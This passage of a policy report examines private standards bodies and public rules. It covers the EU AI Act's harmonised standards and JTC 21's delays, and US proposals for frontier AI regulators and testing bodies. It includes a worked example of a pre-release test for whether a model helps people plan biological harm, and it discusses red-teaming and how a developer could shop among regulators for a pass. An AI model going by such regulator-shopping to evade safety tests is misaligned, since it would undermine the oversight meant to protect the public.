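| Firefighters' gear | Removal of a test that only PFAS barriers passed | NFPA's council, or states by banning PFAS | The council refused, but three states passed bans | 3 years to the first ban |
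| Home sprinklers | New houses without sprinklers | State legislatures | Yes, in 46 states | 4 months to the first bills |
| Cold-weather rules for power plants | Tougher requirements | FERC by order, NERC's board by a special rule | Yes, in part | Over 4 years |
| Pipeline standards | Free access to the boiler code | The pipeline agency, by replacing the code | No, and Congress relaxed its demand | About a year and a half |
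| Grain elevators | Serious limits on dust | OSHA | Yes | 10 years from the explosions of 1977 |

The legislatures that removed the sprinkler requirement started fastest, and they needed no new research or replacement text. Agencies that had to produce evidence for their own rules took a decade or more. This matches the model, but several rows are poor examples of private power. The FCC did not change its radio limits even after the IEEE revised its own standard, and UL could not stop the table saw rule. In both cases the agency itself was the main obstacle.

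Nine disputes can't show how often private bodies block public rules. People remember these cases because somebody sued, petitioned or lobbied hard enough to leave a record. Most of the thousands of standards in the federal database have prompted no such efforts. Officials may have been satisfied with those standards or lacked the knowledge to object. The list also omits any rule that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose.

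The table also doesn't show whether the blocked rules would have been better. Cheit asked whether there was credible evidence that each rule's benefits were more than trivial and not far out of line with its costs. By that test, two of the four public rules in his study were too strict. Among the private ones, the grain elevator standard was too lax, the aviation standard was too strict and the other two were reasonable. Four pairs are too few to generalise from, but they are evidence against assuming that the public interest suffered whenever a private body blocked a public rule.

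Cheit complained in 1990 that writing about private standards was "long on anecdotes but short on systematic analysis". UL then had more than 500 safety standards in force and the CPSC had issued about a dozen, yet researchers had written far more about the CPSC. A better test would take a random sample of standards from the federal database and check whether the agency had wanted each one to be stricter and, if so, what happened when it asked.

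## European standards for the AI Act

Unlike FERC, the European Commission can write technical rules itself if the standards bodies fail to produce them. Article 41 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives it that power. When the standards for the Act came late, the Commission did not use that power, and the EU postponed the legal duties instead.

### From a legal duty to a harmonised standard

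The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its obligations on high-risk systems. These include programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites an estimate that 10–15% of AI systems are high-risk. The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate rules and a code of practice.

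A company that develops a high-risk system (a "provider" in the Act) must manage its risks (Article 9), use suitable data (10), document the system (11), keep logs (12), give users proper instructions (13), let people oversee it (14), and make it accurate, robust and secure (15). Under Article 17 the provider must also run a quality management system, with written procedures and responsibilities for design, testing and dealing with faults. Legislators left the detail to standards, so these articles contain almost no figures that a laboratory could test against.

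The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for those standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. It left out ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate that body. Legislators were still amending the bill when the Commission made the request, and in 2025 the Commission replaced it with one that matched the final text.

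CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Individual experts write the drafts in its five working groups, and national delegations cast the votes. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials had registered as observers, who explain the law to the drafters but don't draft or vote. The Commission's AI Office assesses each finished standard. The Commission has often hired consultants to assess standards for other products, but one firm it used, Ernst & Young, has people on JTC 21, and the Commission decided to assess the AI standards itself.

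If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which gives providers that follow it the usual presumption of conformity. Under the Commission's request, the presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the accuracy requirement.

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own systems, whether or not they use a standard. The main exception is systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. Providers may assess these themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must pay a notified body to do it.

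### What an "appropriate level of accuracy" leaves open

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but plain accuracy can be higher for a useless program than for a useful one. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about the 900 unsuitable applicants, so it is 90% accurate. A second program that accepts 80 of the suitable applicants and 90 of the unsuitable ones is right about 890 people, so it is 89% accurate.

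A committee can avoid this result by requiring providers to count missed suitable candidates separately from unsuitable ones let through. It then has to decide how many misses are tolerable. A miss harms the rejected applicant, while interviewing an unsuitable candidate wastes the employer's time, and no test can determine how to weigh one against the other.

The second program may also treat groups differently. If the suitable applicants are 50 men and 50 women, it might miss 5 of the men (10%) and 15 of the women (30%) and still have an overall accuracy of 89%. The committee could forbid such a gap, cap it, or only require the provider to disclose it. It could also leave open whether a provider may close the gap by missing more men.

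ASTM settled a similar question for playgrounds by setting an HIC limit of 1,000. A single limit is hard to set for AI because one standard has to cover job screening, credit scoring and border control. The alternative is to require each provider to choose, justify and document its own measure, which leaves the value choice with the company selling the system. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said a company could tick every box for detecting bias "and then the harm may still be there".

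The Commission's checklist for assessing standards should limit vagueness, because it calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. But a standard can describe a procedure clearly without setting any limit on the result.

### How the standards fell behind

An early dispute concerned quality management under Article 17. Large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard's concept of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The Commission also rejected the standard, because it addresses risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 eventually agreed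 to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

Some interviewees suspected that big companies were delaying on purpose to keep the work at ISO. They spoke anonymously and offered no documents. A company that only wanted a single global standard would have argued for ISO/IEC 42001 just as hard.

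In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the drafts' scope, their level of detail, and how they fitted together. The April deadline passed without a finished standard.

That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then make final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, where national bodies vote and outsiders can comment. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026.

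Normally the drafters revise a text after the enquiry, and the members then vote on the revised version. Under the fast track, a consumer group could point out a mistake during the enquiry and the standard could still be published uncorrected. If the Commission cited that version, systems that followed it would have a presumption of conformity despite the mistake until JTC 21 finished the next version.

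Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. Supporters said the package balanced urgency with transparency. Consensus mattered more for the fast-tracked drafts than for work on terminology or logging, because the drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which involve the most value judgements.

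Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed where the work stood in July 2026:

| Subject | Standard or draft | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | National bodies had approved it in the final vote |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
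| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, with another vote to follow |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

The first standard to be completed had therefore gone through the ordinary final vote. The drafts on bias and data quality were furthest behind. If their consultations ran for the usual twelve weeks, they would end between late November and late December, leaving hardly any time to meet the target.

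CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Providers that follow the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the consumer organisation ANEC worked on the text from the beginning and that the standard will give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI.

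The legal effect of EN 18286 is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced that the standard "changes everything". Authorities will presume that a provider's procedures are in order, but a company with excellent procedures can still sell an inaccurate program. Without a cited standard for Article 15, the provider has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate and gather its own evidence.

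### Was the postponement a delay veto?

In November 2025, a month after the fast-track decision, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards or other support were available, with a latest possible date. Parliament and the member states' ministers chose fixed dates instead. Stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first old deadline.

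The original proposal would have given JTC 21 a good deal of power, because the committee could have delayed the duties until the latest date it allowed just by working slowly. With fixed dates, any further postponement needs another law.

Postponement also has a lasting effect on which systems the law covers. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment program that goes on sale in spring 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 15 if its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

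The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists "the delayed preparation of standards" first among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The second is that governments were late in setting up their supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Finished standards would not have helped a company that could not find the notified body it needed.

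The Commission was late too. The Act required it to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but it did not open a consultation on a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Less than six weeks before the high-risk duties were due to start, some companies still could not be sure whether they were covered. The draft usefully explained, for example, that software for tuning a gas appliance could be a safety component even if the maker presents it as a way to save fuel, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

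The Act did not make the duties conditional on standards. Parliament and the ministers could legally have let the duties start on time and left each provider to prove compliance with its own evidence, as EU product law has always allowed. This would have been hard on small companies and on authorities that were barely ready.

JTC 21's lateness worked as a delay veto because legislators responded with a postponement. Nobody has shown that committee members planned this, and the Commission helped to create the problem. It requested standards for an unfinished law, issued its own guidelines late, and prepared no replacement text. Even if every standard had been ready, late guidance and delays with national authorities would probably have led to some postponement, though perhaps a shorter one.

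### Common specifications and formal objections

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if it has not already cited a harmonised standard on the subject and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time.

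Common specifications give a provider the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They are stronger in one way, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications or the overlapping parts.

Although the European Commission could point to a missed deadline after April 2025, it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was "not planning to develop common specifications". It said it valued a process that reflects the state of the art and the agreement of industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard failed the Commission's assessment.

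There is a practical case for this restraint, since writing a parallel text would have occupied the same officials who were reviewing JTC 21's drafts and left companies unsure which text to prepare for. But it weakened the Commission's bargaining position, because in the agenda-setter model a fallback that an agency says it won't use puts little pressure on a committee. The Commission was also better placed than the American pipeline agency that could not replace ASME's boiler code. It told the Ombudsman that its February 2025 review had confirmed its expertise to assess the AI standards. Drafting standards is harder than assessing them, but writing a specification for a narrow topic such as logging would have shown whether the Commission could do both.

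Member states and the European Parliament have a different control, the formal objection. Either can tell the Commission, with a detailed explanation, that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it can keep the citation, restrict it, or withdraw it. A restriction might, for example, remove the presumption of conformity from a single clause on bias testing. If the objection comes before citation, the Commission can publish the reference, publish it with a restriction, or not publish it.

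Withdrawal takes away the presumption but does not make any product illegal.

Governments and the Parliament can use this procedure to challenge the content of a standard, but companies and campaign groups cannot. A consumer organisation that thinks a bias test is too weak has to persuade one of them to act. The Commission then rules on the objection, even though it approved the standard itself. This happened when Germany contested the standards for floors and storage tanks.

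### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list, mainly by searching LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part or were named as participants by colleagues. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13, or 9%, from civil society.

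The list is incomplete. The Commission had mentioned more than 200 experts, and the group could not confirm every membership. The group saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reports membership online, but consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to advertise this work.

The Commission has given inconsistent accounts of who takes part in JTC 21. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority of participants. A year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire circulated in the committee, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have used different categories, since an "independent" in one could be a consultant in the other. The full questionnaire results are on a platform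 that outsiders can't access.

Neither count measures influence well, because the working groups seek consensus and only national delegations vote. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, people who worked for Microsoft regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader has to present the position agreed at home, but also helps to shape it. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make similar points, then learning that "they all have the same line manager".

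National committees have few public-interest members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society held two of the 89 seats on the British AI committee and 4% of those on the French one. A similar count of the Dutch committee would have found more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in setting standards. They share about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI, and have no vote. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European trade union confederation runs a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group mostly monitors the work. The four organisations probably have more influence on the wording of AI standards than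 on the final ballots.

The Commission argues that industry's central role is reasonable because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of standards. That argument supports including many company experts, but it does little to justify not disclosing who employs them.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In July, before the Commission had answered, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that standards with legal force need the same openness as other EU law. It wanted the Commission to:

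- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants disclose their interests and clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the representation of societal interests

It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. In late August the Commission said it did not hold the requested documents.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September. She asked to inspect documents and sent the Commission a list of questions about its monitoring of the standards (Anjinho, 2025). Two earlier court rulings were relevant to the inquiry. James Elliott Construction had established that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and Public.Resource.Org had required the Commission to disclose them.

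The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and assess the result. It said it may check that a standard follows EU procedure and covers the legal requirements, but may not otherwise interfere in its technical content. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, so the duty to disclose does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

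The Commission also rejected using the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because they would exclude every AI provider and its expertise. That is a fair objection to adopting the rules in full, but it doesn't answer the demand for affiliations, because a company expert can sit on a committee and disclose who pays for the seat.

The line between law and technical content is also less clear than the Commission's answer suggests. In the job-screening example, the Commission could reject a standard for failing to cover Article 15 if it set no measure of accuracy. But if JTC 21 chose a measure that hid a difference in accuracy between men and women, officials would have to decide whether this was a legal defect or a technical preference.

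By April 2026, the European Ombudsman thought the Commission had clarified its role in monitoring but not the question of openness. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to documents from the drafting process, and asked what legal instruments the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

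The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under a headline about the suggestions, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

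The group lost its main claim but may still get some of what it asked for. Whether the suggestions have any effect depends on how willing the Commission is to press two private organisations. The Ombudsman did not decide whether any AI standard was strict enough.

### The reform proposed in October 2026

The New Standardisation Regulation, which the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026, would change the system built on Regulation 1025/2012, partly to cut the average time for developing a European standard to four years.

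That four-year target would not have kept the AI Act on schedule. JTC 21 needed three years and two months from the Commission's first request to the adoption of EN 18286, and the standard still came too late for August 2026. Four years from that request would have ended in May 2027. Legislators could avoid this problem in future laws by setting a date on which the Commission must start writing common specifications if no standard has arrived, or by allowing more time before a law's duties apply.

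Industry, small firms and consumer groups have different interests in a faster system. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones and often prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Adopting an ISO text is the quickest way to finish a standard, so pressure for speed could help those companies, although the Commission sometimes refuses such texts, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. Small firms need a clear text early because they have no department to interpret Article 15, but they can seldom spare anyone to follow several accelerated drafts at once.

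A shorter drafting stage would also help consumer groups and unions by saving money for the organisations that represent them. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the current regulation found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among the main obstacles for these organisations. But shortening the enquiry, or publishing a standard before anyone has dealt with the comments, would weaken the main way that groups without a vote can influence standards.

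## Proposals for a government-backed frontier AI standards body

The EU assigned the writing of its AI standards to existing organisations, but in the United States several AI companies and scholars would rather create a new body for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department froze Anthropic's strongest models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Proposals to replace these ad hoc arrangements range from private regulators that compete for customers to a federal agency that can block a release.

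### Licensed private regulators

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark first published their proposal for regulatory markets in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026) proposes that the government set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each regulator would write its own rules and tests. The government would check whether the regulator's methods achieve the outcome and later audit the results, rather than approve each rule and test.

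Every AI company the law covers must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on leniency, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. A regulator gets its power to fine a company or impose requirements from its contract with that company and from the government's authorisation, so it could stop a release if those terms allowed it. The government could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

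Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. Every frontier developer would need, by a set date, a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A government expert group would license these companies on the general principle that their work must give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists and other private actors make listed toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and could add numerical limits as it learned more.

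A developer that disagrees with its regulator can hire another, but Hadfield and Clark don't describe a way to appeal a regulator's decision. The public can press the government to set a stricter outcome but has no say in how a regulator tests a particular model.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Hadfield and Clark's work was a major inspiration for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal by the policy researcher Dean Ball. Developers would join voluntarily, and competing private bodies would write technical standards and audit them once a year. A government commission would license these bodies after checking their competence and their independence from industry, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

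A certified developer is protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) when customers misuse its models to harm others. Ball compares this to the telephone system, whose operators are not liable when someone uses a phone to commit fraud. The protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models.

Nobody in this scheme can stop a release. A private body can withdraw a developer's certificate, which exposes the developer to lawsuits again. The commission can revoke the body's licence, and then every company the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. But the commission might hesitate to use a penalty that also falls on careful companies.

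Ball describes no way to appeal a refused certificate, though a developer could apply to another body or go without certification. Injured people could no longer win a lawsuit by showing that a certified developer had been merely careless about misuse, as they may be able to now. Ball suggests possible compromises, such as limiting developers' protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

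### Google's framework and Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Google cited FINRA, NERC, the American Medical Association and state bar associations as models. These bodies have very different powers. FINRA can expel a broker from the industry, but the American Medical Association cannot stop a doctor from practising.

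FARO would write safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include independent and industry members. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. If so, a bad audit could embarrass a developer but would not by itself stop a release.

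Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposed a standards body that would write the test protocols and run the tests. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that affect national security. Most of its board members would be independent, and the US government would oversee the body.

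At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body could not block a release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass before they could be deployed in the United States. Kahn reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a clear and precise road map from the voluntary stage to the compulsory one. Without a road map, developers could keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

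Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, which would require protecting the laboratories from antitrust law.

Neither plan settles how to contest a result. Two weeks after Hassabis's essay, Thomas observed that the proposals so far did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding.

### A self-regulatory organisation with a right of appeal

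Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, tries to fill that gap. In his design, the organisation's technical staff and experts on loan from member companies draft the rules, and the board approves them. Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies elect the industry governors. A candidate for an independent seat needs a majority of each group of governors, and the supervising agency can veto the choice.

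The supervisor must then approve every rule. Thomas would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The supervisor could demand that the organisation write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the response was inadequate. FERC can make the same demand of NERC but cannot write its own rule. Thomas would also require the supervisor to give reasons, take public comments on its requests and stay within the organisation's subject.

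Any American developer with a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train must join. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Foreign developers must follow the rules but cannot vote on them. The supervisor sets the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model.

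A model must pass the organisation's safety tests before anyone deploys it, even inside the company. The organisation can order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor handles heavy fines and suspensions of released models. A developer that disputes a finding first enters a process meant to fix the problem. If that fails, the developer gets a formal decision and can appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

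Congress would have to pass a law to make all this binding. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust law.

### Separate testers or a federal agency

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would split these tasks among several organisations. They want funders outside the AI industry to pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks. Institutions with a public-interest record would evaluate the models. For example, RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, could do this alongside a civil-liberties group.

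Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers sign multi-year agreements linking the funding they give the body to the access they give it, including to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They do not specify who could stop a release or how to contest a result.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The agency would write and enforce mandatory rules itself. Under ordinary American administrative law, anyone could comment on its proposed rules, and a developer could challenge a blocked release in court. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, modelled on the International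 Atomic Energy Agency.

| Design | Must developers join? | Who can stop a release? | How can a developer contest a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | Yes, but they choose the regulator | The regulator, if its terms allow | Switch regulator |
| Opt-in certification | No | Nobody | Try another body or do without |
| FARO | Audits are voluntary | Nobody, while audits are voluntary | Not specified |
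| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first | Nobody at first, later the body | Not specified |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Yes | The organisation or its supervisor | Board, supervisor, then court |
| Amodei's federal agency | Yes | The agency | Court, under ordinary law |

### A disputed test under two designs

Suppose a standards body tests whether a model helps untrained people plan dangerous biological work. Thirty volunteers use the model, thirty use only a search engine, and biologists judge whether their plans are workable. The model fails if it raises the share of workable plans by more than ten percentage points. Nine volunteers succeed with the model (30%) and five succeed without it (17%), so the model fails.

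The developer objects that the groups are too small. If one person in six succeeds without help, a model that gave no help would still fail this test about one time in nine.

Under Thomas's design, the developer can ask for a larger trial during the first, informal process. If the organisation refuses, the developer can appeal as far as a federal court. The judges would probably ask whether the supervisor had reasonable evidence, and would be unlikely to design a better trial. Thomas doesn't say whether the model could go on sale during the appeal. If it couldn't, a developer might win only after rivals had released a better model.

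Under Hadfield and Clark's design, the developer has no right of appeal but can hire another licensed regulator, which might run a better test or just produce a more favorable result by chance.

Suppose instead that seven volunteers succeed with the model and five without it. The gap is under seven points, so the model passes. Outside scientists object that a model that really raised the success rate by 15 points would still pass a test this small more than a third of the time. If a developer could take that model to three regulators using the same test, the developer would get at least one pass about three times in four. A government could prevent this by requiring developers to report failed tests to the next regulator.

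The scientists have no right of appeal under either design. Under Thomas's design, they could ask the supervisor to take action against the developer, but American courts seldom review an agency's refusal to enforce a rule. They might do better to petition the supervisor for a stricter testing rule, because the supervisor would normally have to justify refusing, as the FCC had to over its radio exposure limits.

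Under Hadfield and Clark's design, the scientists could take their calculation to the expert group that licenses the regulators. Rival regulators would have a commercial reason to support them. But the group would judge the regulator's licence, so the model might stay on sale.

The scientists would also need to see the test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the ratings, giving the findings to the laboratory in confidence and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. If the public saw only "pass", nobody outside could calculate the test's error rate. The group sizes and the pass mark would be safe to publish, since neither would help anyone make a weapon.

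### Which institution suits fast-moving science

Each of these designs requires someone to decide how many volunteers are enough and where to set the pass mark. Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that formal bodies such as ISO are the wrong choice for the newest problems. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, and consensus is hard to reach while researchers still disagree about methods. Some interviewees said efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that were nearly settled.

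Roberts and Ziosi would leave "trailing-edge" problems, such as management procedures, to formal bodies because practice there is well established. Faster groups, such as government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, would write the detailed tests. But they don't expect industry to do this unprompted. Internet companies had to agree on protocols for their networks to connect, whereas a company can sell a model without agreeing with anyone on a safety test. International agreement is also harder to reach on fairness than on biological weapons, since discrimination law varies by country, though the problem of speed applies to both.

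In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary private standards work better than government regulation because they draw on more expertise, adapt faster, cross borders more easily and leave room for experiment. European officials spent over a year drafting a law for single-purpose AI systems, then had to revise it after ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers in Europe and California also used the amount of computation in training as a sign of danger, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then reportedly matched leading models with much less computation. Thomas's threshold has the same weakness, and he wants the supervisor to eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

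Mueller and Yoo count industry consortia as standards bodies, while Roberts and Ziosi mean ISO and similar organisations, so they disagree less than it first appears. Europe's experience supports Roberts and Ziosi on formal bodies, since JTC 21 took more than three years to finish its first AI standard. Mueller and Yoo concede that companies may ignore a voluntary standard that costs them money, but expect lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation to prevent this. However, a threat works only if companies believe it, and table saw makers had little reason to believe they would be regulated.

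AI companies already test their own models, but Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to treating those evaluations as standards. In other industries, such as playground surfacing, people first agree on a standard and then test for compliance. AI companies often publish a test without agreement on what result would be acceptable, and they can choose the tests that suit them. Abdu and Jacobs argue that calling this standard-setting gives the companies authority they have not earned.

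Their criticism applies to the ten-point limit in the biological test. Statisticians can calculate how often a test with thirty volunteers will be wrong, but that doesn't settle how much extra risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark give that choice to the government, at least in principle, though their expert group would settle much of it by interpreting "high confidence". Hassabis's body would write and apply the tests, so its board would probably make the choice. Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with the public represented in both, but they do not expect this to remove the political disagreement.

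### Capture and stifling

Critics of industry-funded bodies expect the companies to capture them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Thomas relies on the independent majority to prevent capture and would also fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the levy on to their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten the budget. The levy is a good protection against financial pressure, but the staff would still depend on developers for much of what they knew about new models.

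Competition between regulators is a weaker safeguard for frontier AI than elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market of regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a type of AI. A regulator with one or two clients can't easily risk offending them. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded federal oversight, as a warning that private checks fail when the government neglects its own role.

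Mueller and Yoo reply that public regulators are open to capture too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did.

The opposite objection is that a new body would stifle innovation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, but Axios notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including most work by start-ups and universities. Thomas argues that the cost of taking part is small for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, and proposes that the law cap the levy. Ball expects competition between private bodies to keep their rules from growing more complicated, and under his proposal a developer who finds every body too expensive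 can stay out.

Thomas worries more that the organisation would write only the minimum the law required. His remedy is the supervisor's power to write a rule itself, which would work only if the supervisor kept enough experts to use that power.

Nguyen and colleagues think the science is too immature for a single test to settle whether a model is safe. They would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. This would spare developers some delays over unreliable tests. But it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, because a company can follow good procedures and still build a model that helps someone make a weapon.

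## What laboratories and governments have set up for frontier AI

In early December 2026, the United States still had no national body that could set a pass mark for frontier models. It had some state laws, a set of signed voluntary commitments and several plans. The planned federal role had shrunk over the previous six months.

### The restrictions of summer 2026

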